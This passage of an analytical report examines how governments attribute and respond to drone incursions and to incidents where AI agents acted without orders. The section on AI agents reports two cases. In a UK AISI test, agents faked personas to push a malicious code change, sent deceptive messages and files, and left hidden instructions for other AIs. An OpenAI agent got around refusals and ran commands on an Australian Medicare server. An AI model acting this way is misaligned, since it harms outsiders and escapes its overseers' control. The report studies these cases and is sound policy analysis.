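Both countries then strengthened their defences. Belgium approved an initial €50 million counter-drone package. Germany gave its police explicit power to shoot drones down and set up a joint centre for federal police, state authorities and the armed forces. Until then, the German military could shoot at drones only directly over its own installations, as Edwards and colleagues explain. Lithuania and Romania also authorised their forces to destroy intruding drones in peacetime. After long resisting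 the change, the US Congress extended counter-drone powers to trained state and local police in December 2025.

Legal authority to shoot down a drone is of little use when the shot could hit something else. The Irish naval crew that saw four drones off Dublin held fire because the drones were already heading for land and it would have had to fire towards the Irish coast. A year earlier, near the British air base at Lakenheath, jammers had not worked against suspected drones, and a police helicopter that tried to follow them was called off for safety reasons.

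The European Union's larger response is the European Drone Defence Initiative, a planned network of sensors, jammers and interceptors. Pistorius and Macron criticised the original proposal, which the European Commission had called a drone wall. Edwards and colleagues point out that even a complete network would deal with drones only after they entered European airspace. It would give governments no authority over a ship that launched them.

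### Poland and Romania: known drones, uncertain intent

Up to 24 Russian drones crossed into Poland on the night of 9–10 September 2025, during a large attack on Ukraine. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s took off, and allied pilots shot down at least three of the drones. The drones' make was never seriously in doubt, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk blamed Russia within hours. Polish officials later said that a missile from one of their own fighters had probably caused the best-known damage, to a house in the village of Wyryki.

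The dispute was about whether Russia had sent the drones into Poland on purpose. Poland said it had. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus said jamming had sent the drones off course. US President Donald Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, and Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk publicly replied that it was not.

Some evidence supported Tusk's view. Ukraine's air force counted about 415 drones in that night's attack, so roughly 5% ended up in Poland. Several flew towards Rzeszów, the main airport for military aid to Ukraine. But jamming could also explain the number and the route.

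Poland did not have to establish whether Russia had been testing its defences or merely flying drones carelessly near the border before responding. It asked for consultations under Article 4, and on 12 September NATO launched Operation Eastern Sentry to reinforce air defences from the Baltic to the Black Sea. These steps were justified either way. The operation relied largely on forces that NATO members had already deployed, and it had no budget or command of its own. Edwards and colleagues think it was mainly meant as a signal to Moscow.

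Days later, a Russian attack drone spent nearly 50 minutes in Romanian airspace. Two F-16s followed it, and a new law allowed the pilots to destroy it. The defence minister, Ionuț Moșteanu, said they had come very close to doing so, but they held fire because debris or an explosion could have hurt people below. The drone then left towards Ukraine. Romania knew the drone was Russian and summoned Russia's ambassador, so uncertainty about the operator cannot explain why the pilots held fire.

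Allied leaders disagreed about what to do next time. Tusk promised to shoot down anything that violated Polish territory, while NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, defended restraint as proportionate. Later that year the head of NATO's Military Committee, Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, suggested that a pre-emptive strike might sometimes count as defensive. Russia called his remarks irresponsible, and Italy publicly distanced itself from them. A pre-emptive strike would also require much better attribution than shooting down a drone that a pilot can see, because the government would have to identify the people who were about to launch one.

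### The Baltic states and a friendly operator

In most of the publicised drone incidents in the Baltic states in 2026, the drones probably came from Ukraine, a friendly country. Ukraine was attacking ports and factories in north-western Russia, and some of its drones ended up over Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Other drones in the region were Russian or came from Belarus. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted nine incidents in the three countries in 2025 and at least 15 more in 2026 by late May.

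On 19 May 2026 a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over southern Estonia. Lithuania's public broadcaster, LRT (2026), reports that this was the first time a NATO fighter had shot down a drone in Baltic airspace. Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, said commanders had decided to shoot it down based on its trajectory. He thought the drone had most probably been meant for a target in Russia.

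Estonia's armed forces said the drone that Romanian F-16s shot down in Estonian airspace was "likely of Ukrainian origin" and reported heavy Russian jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation, according to The Aviationist's *Romanian F-16s Shoot Down Rogue Drone in Estonian Airspace* (2026). Spoofing makes a drone calculate a false position, so it may fly in the wrong direction. Ukraine apologised the same day.

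The pilot came from the air force that had held fire over Romania eight months earlier. Romania Insider's *Romanian F-16 shoots down drone in Estonia during NATO air policing mission* (2026) quotes a Romanian minister as saying that an F-16 can shoot down a drone only when several conditions are met at once. The circumstances of the shot seem to explain the different outcomes, since knowing that the drone over Romania was Russian had not made the pilots more willing to fire.

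By December 2026 Estonia had counted 39 Ukrainian drones in its airspace on 12 days. Six had fallen on its territory, one after hitting a power station chimney at Auvere. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that Martin Herem, the new defence minister, saw no reason to doubt that the flights were unintended. He noted that Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against Russian targets nearby, that most of those that entered Estonia stayed for only minutes, and that nothing in the recovered parts contradicted Ukraine's account.

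Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, fewer than 2% strayed, compared with about 5% in the Polish case. The comparison is rough because the routes and jamming differed, but it fits Herem's explanation. He also said he could not explain a drone that reached Estonia on 11 November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia.

Estonia was willing to accept the explanation because it wanted Ukraine to keep attacking Russia. In June its foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said stray Ukrainian drones were acceptable for the sake of defeating Russia, according to *В Естонії прокоментували падіння на території НАТО українських дронів* (Костенко, 2026). Pevkur still told Ukraine to plan drone routes as far from NATO territory as possible.

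The political damage was greater in Latvia. On 7 May several drones entered the country from Russia, and one came down at an oil depot in Rēzekne. Latvian officials suspected the drones were Ukrainian. The defence minister had to resign over the handling of this and earlier incidents, his party left the coalition, and the government fell. Latvian politicians punished their own ministers for failing to stop the drones but did not punish Ukraine.

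Russia blamed the Baltic states, and on the day of the Estonian shoot-down its foreign intelligence service said Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from Latvia. The service threatened retaliation and said modern surveillance could locate a launch site precisely, according to AP's *NATO jet shoots down what's believed to be a Ukrainian drone* (2026). Latvia denied the accusation. But a Ukrainian drone that strayed over Latvia and then flew back into Russia would leave a radar track coming from Latvia, which Moscow could mistake for, or present as, proof of a launch from Latvia.

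The Baltic governments became quicker to issue warnings, but not necessarily better at identifying incoming drones. On 20 May Lithuania issued its first red air alert, and people in Vilnius took shelter. On 1 September a drone approached the Estonian city of Narva and turned back before the border, while another crossed it farther south. Myronyshena (2026) reports in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* that Turkish jets took off but did not fire. On 27 November Latvia sent up an interceptor drone, but it returned without identifying where the intruder had come from, according to Cole (2026) in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*.

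Estonia's radars track objects below 100 metres only intermittently. Herem says that keeping the country's anti-drone weapons ready day and night would take more than 1,000 people all year, which he considers unreasonable in peacetime.

### Abqaiq

The attack on Saudi Arabia's oil industry on 14 September 2019 did far more damage than any of these flights. Drones and cruise missiles hit the Abqaiq processing plant and the Khurais oilfield. Nobody died, but the attack cut Saudi oil output by 5.7 million barrels a day, or about half. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen then at war with Saudi Arabia, claimed to have carried out the attack with ten drones.

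The US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, blamed Iran the same day. On 18 September the Saudi defence ministry displayed wreckage from 18 drones and seven cruise missiles. It said that Iran had sponsored the attack and that the weapons had come from the north, whereas Yemen is to the south, but it had not yet established where they were launched. On 23 September Britain, France and Germany also held Iran responsible. A United Nations panel of experts later concluded that the Houthis were unlikely to have carried out the attack. Iran denied involvement.

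Trump said the day after the attack that the United States was "locked and loaded", depending on verification. He then imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank and sent troops and air defences to Saudi Arabia. Two American officials later told Reuters that the United States had also carried out a secret cyber operation against Iran. Neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia openly attacked Iran in response.

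The false claim of responsibility did little to mislead the United States about who sponsored the attack. It may have made restraint easier by giving other governments a reason to wait, but the United States could still have struck Iran. Saudi Arabia had a more practical reason to hold back, because another attack could have hit the same plants.

### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan near the Syrian border, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40. President Joe Biden blamed militias backed by Iran the same day. The Islamic Resistance in Iraq, a coalition of such militias, claimed that day's attacks on American bases, and by 31 January the White House had attributed the Tower 22 attack to the coalition. American officials pointed in particular to Kataib Hezbollah, one of its strongest members. Iran denied ordering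 the attack.

On 2 February American aircraft struck more than 85 targets at seven sites in Iraq and Syria. The targets belonged to several militias and to the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that supports them. Five days later an American drone killed a Kataib Hezbollah commander in Baghdad. The United States did not attack Iran itself.

The name "Islamic Resistance in Iraq" covered several groups, and Washington never publicly proved which of them had launched the drone or showed that anyone in Tehran had given the order. The second and third findings of attribution were therefore incomplete when the strikes began. The United States struck a range of related groups that was wide enough to include the probable operator, all of which it already considered hostile.

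### Deaths, certainty or a weak target?

The cases differ in several ways at once:

| Case | Harm | Time to naming | Party named | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langley, 2023 | Cancelled night training | Never | Nobody | Fighters moved to another base |
| New Jersey, 2024 | Public alarm | Four weeks to an official explanation | No hostile party | Month-long drone bans |
| Denmark, 2025 | Airport closed for four hours | Never | Nobody, with hints at Russia | Allied help, civilian drone ban, new equipment |
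| Belgium, 2025 | Airport closures | Never formally | Nobody, with hints at Russia | Allied help, €50 million for defences |
| Germany, 2025 | Airport closures | Never formally | Suspicion of Russia | New police powers, joint drone centre |
| Poland, 2025 | A damaged house | Same day | Russia | Shoot-downs, Article 4, Eastern Sentry |
| Romania, 2025 | None | Same day | Russia | Jets held fire, diplomatic protest |
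| Latvia, May 2026 | A drone crash at an oil depot | Within two weeks | Ukraine, as a suspicion | Defence minister resigned, government fell |
| Estonia, May 2026 | None reported | Same day | Ukraine, as the probable operator | Shoot-down, apology accepted |
| Abqaiq, 2019 | Half of Saudi oil output | Same day | Iran | Sanctions, troops, reported cyber operation |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Three deaths, over 40 injuries | Same day | Militias backed by Iran | Air strikes on more than 85 targets |

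A government's certainty about who sent the drones explains the least about when it uses force. Poland, Romania and, after the Abqaiq attack, the United States were all confident about which state was behind the drones, but none of them openly attacked it. A government does need some idea of whom to attack. Denmark lacked that, but better evidence would probably not have led it to use force over an airport closure.

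Deaths better predict how forcefully a government responds, and earlier clashes between the United States and Iran or Iran-backed militias support this. From mid-October 2023 until the Tower 22 attack, these militias attacked American forces in Iraq and Syria more than 160 times. The United States responded with several rounds of limited air strikes, the most severe of which followed attacks that injured Americans. It launched much larger strikes only after the three deaths at Tower 22. When Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft in June 2019 and claimed responsibility, Trump called off a planned strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate. That December, a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq, and the United States bombed Kataib Hezbollah two days later.

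Those earlier strikes on the militias also show that the United States sometimes retaliates even when no one has died. It bombed a militia over injuries, but did not bomb Iran after an attack that cut Saudi Arabia's oil production by half. The weakness of the target seems to explain the difference better than deaths do.

The threshold for retaliation given earlier, C/(B + C), helps to show why. B is the benefit of punishing the right party, and C is the harm of punishing the wrong one. C is small if the suspect is a militia that is already an enemy and can do little in return. If C is 0.25 and B is 1, just over 20% confidence is enough to justify retaliation. A powerful suspect raises C, but it can also hit back when it is guilty, which reduces B. If its counterattack would do more harm than the punishment does good, B is negative and the victim should hold back even if it is certain who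 attacked. Saudi Arabia may have been in that position after Abqaiq.

Deaths therefore seem to best explain how hard the United States hit back, while the target's weakness seems to best explain whom it hit. The Baltic cases add a factor that the three explanations leave out: whether the victim wants to stay on good terms with the operator. Russian drones over Poland led to an emergency NATO meeting, while a Ukrainian drone over Estonia led to an apology and advice about flight routes. Neither incursion killed anyone. The operators' likely intentions also differed, but Estonia had obvious reasons to believe Ukraine, while Poland had no such reasons to believe Russia.

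These cases are weak evidence of what leads governments to retaliate. Only the attacks on Abqaiq and Tower 22 caused severe harm, and they differ in many ways. The Abqaiq attack damaged an ally's property, while the Tower 22 attack killed American soldiers. Different presidents were in office, and in 2024 the United States was already exchanging fire with the militias. Any of these differences could explain why the United States launched air strikes after Tower 22 but not after Abqaiq. Harm and certainty about the operator also tend to rise together, because a drone that explodes leaves wreckage to examine, unlike one that flies home.

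None of the eleven cases includes the most important combination, in which a drone kills citizens of a state that is confident a nuclear power sent it. The closest event in Europe came in 2022, when a missile killed two people at Przewodów in Poland. Poland and NATO soon concluded that it had probably come from Ukrainian air defences.

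## How governments responded to AI agents that acted without orders

Estonia could accept Ukraine's apology for a stray drone the same day, because NATO pilots had seen the drone and its likely origin was clear. In two incidents in 2026, AI agents acted against outsiders without orders, and the victims had far less evidence of who was responsible. Some saw only suspicious strangers online. The Australian government apparently noticed nothing until the operator wrote to it.

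### The British test that reached real people

In late July 2026 someone proposed a change to an open-source software project. Several people pressed one of the project's maintainers to approve it, but the maintainer saw that the change was malicious and refused. When others challenged the proposal in public, its author edited earlier posts to make them look harmless.

An AI agent had invented the author and the supporters. It was running on machines at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI had given it a hacking puzzle inside a simulated network, but the agent targeted real software to try to solve it.

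AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of this test with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Besides attacking the software project, agents sent people deceptive messages and harmful files and left hidden instructions for other AI systems. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

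Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If each run used one model, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. This rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate on the puzzle, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

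The people the agents approached could not tell that a British government body, AISI, was behind the activity. Maintainers could see only an account's posts and its name, which was false. GitHub, where most of this happened, may have had more information, since platforms usually record users' IP addresses. But some of the traffic went through Tor, which would have concealed AISI's address. The agents' messages to one another may have been the best public clue because they suggested a test, but many organisations run such tests.

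An experienced investigator might well have suspected a foreign state. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a contributor using the name Jia Tan had hidden a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Other accounts, probably fake, had earlier pressed the tool's maintainer to hand over more control. Many researchers thought a state was responsible.

Tracing the agent to AISI could have made the misunderstanding worse. The investigator would have correctly identified the operator as part of the British government and could easily have concluded that Britain ordered the attack. A government will look guilty when one of its own bodies is the operator, even if nobody gave an order, whereas the lack of an order is at least an obvious possibility when the operator is a private company.

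### What AISI did when it found out

AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its own security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor. An organisation can still see when its own machines are using Tor. Staff read the agent's records, found the malicious proposal and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then the agents' unsanctioned activity had lasted up to three days. It might have lasted longer if no data had left through Tor, because AISI was relying on general monitoring that it had not designed to watch the test.

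AISI told GitHub what the agents had done, and GitHub helped it remove what they had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI says it also contacted other affected parties. It then published its account, and plans an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

AISI also changed how it runs tests. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in these hacking tests. AISI is building finer controls on what agents can reach and adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. It is also checking that puzzles have a legitimate solution and auditing earlier tests for similar behaviour.

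AISI's word "unsanctioned" is fair, but AISI still bears some responsibility. It had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the puzzle appear unsolvable within the rules. Those instructions can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went out of bounds when they had everything they needed. AISI acknowledges nearly all of this, and also that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved.

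### The email to Services Australia

In the early hours of 19 June in Australia, still 18 June in the United States, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, adds the contacts with the signals directorate and OpenAI:

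| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the security flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency | 89 |
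| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator heard of it | 93 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details | 96 |

OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for nearly two-thirds of the 84 days. It found out only because the Hugging Face intrusion prompted it to review billions of earlier runs. It then waited another 29 days. Human Resources Director's *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete.

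That would be a poor reason to wait if the victim had noticed the intrusion. A short message saying "it was our agent" can stop a search for the culprit, and the details can follow later. Russia would have been an obvious place for Australian investigators to start looking, because the government had imposed sanctions on a Russian man after hackers stole the data of 9.7 million customers of the health insurer Medibank in 2022. In early September Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Marles, Altman did not mention the breach.

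The Australian side was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public reports of security flaws, which staff checked once a day. The email named OpenAI as the source and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but it looked like a report of a flaw, so the agency treated it as one. Staff tested the flaw for days and did not ask OpenAI for details until 12 days after the email arrived. Testing was sensible because anyone can send an email in a company's name, but confirming the flaw didn't establish who had used it. A phone call to OpenAI could have helped with that on the first day.

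The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also finds that the government's procedures, which were designed and tested for malicious attacks, did not suit an incident like this one. Officials weren't sure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its policy implications early on.

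### What the prime minister said and did

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public about two weeks after the email. By then his staff were worried that OpenAI might announce it first, according to Information Age. An operator that confesses also gains some control over when the public finds out, which is normally up to the government that names the attacker.

Albanese said the agent had found a way around repeated refusals and that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government set up a task force, and a possible referral to the federal police was under discussion. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry into AI and apologised.

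Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, quotes Kwon as saying OpenAI had learnt "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". Kwon supported mandatory reporting of breaches. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company would have told the government within days. Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites in its own records, so it had no such breach to report.

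OpenAI's September statement covered four agencies, and the company later notified the government of a sixth site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Operators that set their own disclosure thresholds decide which of their agents' acts victims are told about. OpenAI told the Institute of Health and Welfare, one of the first four agencies, only on 24 September because the incident had fallen below its threshold.

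Albanese spoke more warmly of OpenAI than of the incident. On 29 September he called the company "very constructive and open". In November he called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Public opinion gave his government reason to be stern. In an August survey that Pearlman cites, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The government also wants American AI companies to invest in the country, which gave it a reason to be friendly.

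On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, with penalties for companies that do not quickly report cyber incidents. It accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

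### Did the agent break in?

Some security researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) describes Recorded Future News's review of archived copies of the site. The site's code directed visitors to a guest entrance that needed no password, and the portal had required no login for more than a decade. The files that Albanese said the agent had written to the server could have been charts, which the portal produced automatically for any visitor. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the outlet it was unclear whether this was "a hack in the normal sense of the term".

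OpenAI's email, which became public later, makes an innocent explanation less likely. OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to run commands on the server, had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file. Services Australia had also confirmed a flaw. The guest entrance may explain why the agent needed no password, but not how it could run commands on the server. Most likely, the site let the agent in and the agent then did something the site was not meant to allow.

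The email also said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or login details. When Recorded Future News published its review on 25 September, neither side had released the agent's logs. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's account of what its agent took.

The dispute matters less to a government deciding how to respond than it would to a court. If investigators had found the test file in June without knowing who put it there, they would have had good reason to suspect that an intruder was preparing to return.

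### Attribution by confession

In both cases, the victims learned who was responsible from the operator. OpenAI likewise told Hugging Face that it was responsible. Hugging Face's logs helped, but OpenAI made the connection. None of the organisations targeted by the three operators' agents has publicly shown that it could have identified the operator on its own.

Outside researchers could help identify who operated the agents. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public web records to find AI agents that had probed the Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites in May and June. It linked them to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI, and OpenAI said that much of the activity overlapped with cases it was reviewing. Transluce also found that the agents had been doing ordinary data retrieval, which gives some independent support to OpenAI's claim that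 it had not sent them to attack anyone. But Transluce's method depended on the earlier attribution, which would not exist for a new operator.

When an AI agent is known to have acted without orders, its operator will nearly always have disclosed that fact. If an operator says nothing, its agent's intrusion looks like any other unsolved hack, and investigators will probably classify it as crime or espionage. No one has publicly identified the operators behind the intrusions in Thailand and Taiwan. The evidence suggests that these were deliberate attacks, but outsiders can't check what the operators asked for. Researchers therefore can't use the disclosed cases to estimate how often operators disclose such acts.

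The confessions were also unusually easy to make. AISI exists to find and publish dangerous behaviour in AI models, so disclosing an embarrassing incident served its purpose. OpenAI had already admitted to the Hugging Face intrusion and was reviewing its past runs under public scrutiny. Nobody had been hurt, and the main recipients were GitHub, an American platform, and the Australian government, which wanted to work with AI companies. These conditions probably made the victims more willing to believe the acts were accidental, though neither GitHub nor Australia has said so.

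### Would an operator confess to a rival?

No operator has publicly admitted that its AI agent broke into a rival state's ministry or military without orders, so what follows is inference. Suppose that confessing costs the operator F, and that if it keeps quiet and someone traces the act to it, the cost is K. If the chance of being traced is *q*, silence costs *q*K on average, and confessing is cheaper only if

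*q* > F/K

With invented costs, the bar could look like this:

| Victim | Cost of confessing, F | Cost of being caught, K | Confessing is cheaper if the chance of being traced is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly government | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| A rival that believes an honest confession | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| A rival that treats any confession as a cover story | 9 | 10 | 90% |

The bar for confessing rises when a rival punishes those who confess almost as harshly as those it catches, because the operator then gains very little by confessing. A rival's dangerousness alone doesn't raise it, since doubling both F and K leaves the bar unchanged. The formula leaves out conscience and law, and it treats leaks only as part of *q*. A company with thousands of employees may have to assume a high chance that one of them will talk, whereas a military unit can keep a secret better.

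States sometimes admit accidents to rivals. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. India admitted this two days later, after Pakistan had publicly described the flight. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation, but India did not agree to one. In 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States apologised, blamed outdated maps and paid compensation, but China rejected the explanation.

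Both governments had little to gain from silence, because the victims knew or would soon have known whose weapon it was. AI agents are much harder to trace. A government whose agent entered a rival's defence ministry might reasonably think that nobody would find out. Confessing would also expose a secret system and perhaps, through its logs, other operations. Denial would often be safer for that government, but it could endanger a third country if the rival blamed that country instead.

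A private company would probably be in a harder position than OpenAI was in Australia. If an American company found that its agent had entered a Chinese ministry's systems, it would presumably tell the American government before the Chinese government. American officials might want to warn China to avoid a crisis, but they might instead want to keep the access, or to say nothing in case China did not believe them. The company might then not tell China even if it was willing to.

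A friendly government can influence this calculation through its laws. Penalties for failing to report an incident raise K, so they encourage confession. Making it a crime to fail to prevent the harm also raises F, because a company's confession could be the first evidence against the company. Australia is considering both laws. The reporting penalties would encourage confession less if Australia prosecuted companies that reported promptly as readily as those that hid the incident.

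Even an operator willing to admit responsibility has to notice what its agent did and say so before the victim retaliates. AISI noticed its agents' activity within about three days, but OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice what its agent had done to the Medicare portal. The United States bombed militias in Iraq and Syria five days after the attack on Tower 22. If a victim retaliated that quickly, an operator as slow as OpenAI was in June might not discover its mistake until seven weeks after the retaliation.

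## How an unattributed incident can grow into a wider conflict

The rocket attack that killed an American contractor in Iraq on 27 December 2019 led to a much larger loss of life within two weeks. The United States blamed Kataib Hezbollah and bombed it. On 3 January an American drone killed Qasem Soleimani, the Iranian general who commanded the Quds Force. On 8 January Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq. A few hours later an Iranian air defence crew, on alert for American retaliation, shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard.

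Kataib Hezbollah denied firing the rockets. In February 2020 The New York Times reported that Iraqi military and intelligence officials thought Islamic State was more likely to have fired them, because they came from an area where the group was active. American officials said they had evidence against the militia but did not publish it. Washington and Tehran were already close to fighting, so the rockets were probably not the only cause of the escalation. But the sequence included a possible misattribution, a large response after many smaller attacks, and a nervous crew firing at the wrong aircraft, any of which can happen without the others.

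### Blaming the wrong state

A wrong accusation leads to war in four steps. The victim blames an innocent state, acts against it before anyone corrects the mistake, and does serious harm. The accused state then retaliates. Preventing any one of these steps would stop the escalation.

Delay is the simplest way to prevent the second step. Suppose that a victim suspects the wrong state and that its investigators have a 20% chance each day of discovering the mistake. The chance that the victim still suspects the wrong state is 80% after one day, 33% after five days (the time between the Tower 22 attack and the American air strikes), and under 1% after three weeks. Real investigations progress less steadily, and leaders who have already named a culprit may stop looking for another.

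People readily name a suspect when asked. In an experiment by Sukin and Hedgecock, 245 cadets at the US Military Academy read about an attack in Somalia by insurgents with no stated sponsor. Asked to guess, 141 thought a state was behind it. Of the cadets, 44 named Iran, 29 China, 20 Russia and 9 Somalia, though the description gave hardly any reason to choose between them. But only 8% of the cadets who read this version wanted to retaliate against the state they suspected, while 72% wanted to retaliate against the insurgents.

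### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998 American officials mistakenly suspected Iraq of breaking into at least 11 unclassified military computer systems, in a case called Solar Sunrise. Investigators corrected the mistake in about three weeks. Officials suspected Iraq because the United States was sending about 2,000 marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute over weapons inspections, and because the intruders had come through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023).

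The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), a memo to all its field offices, mentions that the Defense Department was concerned about the scale and timing of the intrusions. The concern was reasonable because the intruders had reached logistics and administrative systems that the military needed to deploy its forces.

The timing and the route were both weaker evidence of Iraqi involvement than they seemed. Hackers attacked the Pentagon's computers so often that some intrusions would have coincided with almost any deployment. The route through Emirnet proved little because these intrusions also involved machines at Harvard and Notre Dame, and nobody concluded that those universities were working for Iraq.

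Investigators found the intruders through ordinary police work. To get court orders, they had to present specific facts, so a theory about Iraq was not enough. Harvard handed over its records. A civilian whose computer the intruders had used agreed to stop it from deleting old logs, then gave the logs to the Air Force. Investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had been guiding them.

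The investigators had time because nobody had died and the intruders had not entered any classified systems. The intruders also kept coming back, which gave investigators new traces to follow. Michael Vatis, who ran the FBI's new centre for protecting infrastructure, credits the quick result to a single body coordinating the many agencies involved.

The United States was also lucky that on 23 February the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, reached an agreement with Iraq that put off a war. If American bombing had already begun and military logistics had then failed, officials would have found it much harder to wait for court orders.

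### Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. The strike was misattributed to Russia for about a day. The Associated Press, citing a senior American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also blamed Russia and called for action.

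The Polish government was more careful, calling the missile "Russian-made", a description that also fit the Soviet-designed missiles in Ukraine's air defences. President Andrzej Duda said there was no conclusive evidence of who had launched it. Poland summoned Russia's ambassador, put some military units on higher alert and considered asking for consultations under Article 4.

President Joe Biden, meeting allied leaders at a summit in Bali, said the missile was unlikely to have come from Russia, given its trajectory. On 16 November, Duda and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile. Poland decided it did not need to invoke Article 4, and the Associated Press withdrew its report.

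Good evidence arrived quickly because allied forces were already watching the airspace due to the war, and Polish investigators controlled the crater and the wreckage. Calling the missile "Russian-made" also helped, because the Polish government could change its mind without retracting an accusation against Moscow. It also mattered that only one missile landed. If three more had landed that evening, an accident would have seemed much less likely, even if all four had come from the same faulty battery.

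An AI agent that broke into a hospital's network would leave no evidence comparable to that trajectory. The victim's government could word its statements as carefully as Poland did, but it might have to keep doing so for weeks.

### A third party that wants a fight

Zelensky at first rejected the finding that the missile was Ukrainian. There is no evidence that Ukraine staged the explosion, but Ukraine would have benefited if NATO had blamed Russia. A third party with a similar interest could deliberately attack one of two rivals and leave evidence against the other. The victim would then retaliate, and the accused state would respond to what it saw as unprovoked aggression. Cold War strategists called a war started this way "catalytic".

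In 1954, agents of Israeli military intelligence planted firebombs in Egypt, including in American libraries, hoping to damage Egypt's relations with the United States and Britain. The plot collapsed after a bomb caught fire in an agent's pocket.

A third party would find it difficult to provoke a conflict between two rivals, because it has to fool the victim about who attacked and then rely on both rivals to respond with force. If each of these three steps has a 30% chance of success, the plot works 2.7% of the time. AI agents could make it easier to try repeatedly, and with 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 75%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since every failure gives investigators more evidence and makes the next victim more suspicious.

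If a third party stages an attack to provoke a conflict between two rival states, the rivals can defeat the plot by comparing what they know. A bare denial from the accused state is weak evidence. Records that the victim can check against its own are much more useful, but a government may not want to show them to a rival. The plot is therefore most likely to work when the two states have already stopped talking.

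### Shooting before identifying

New powers to shoot down drones can also lead to a wider conflict. A government worried about drones may let its forces fire sooner and with less certainty about the target. They could then mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone or missile and kill people from an allied or rival country.

The United States faced a harmless version of this problem in February 2023. After a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the country, the military adjusted its radars to pick up smaller and slower objects. Over the next several days, American fighters shot down three unidentified objects over Alaska, Canada and Lake Huron. President Biden later said they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

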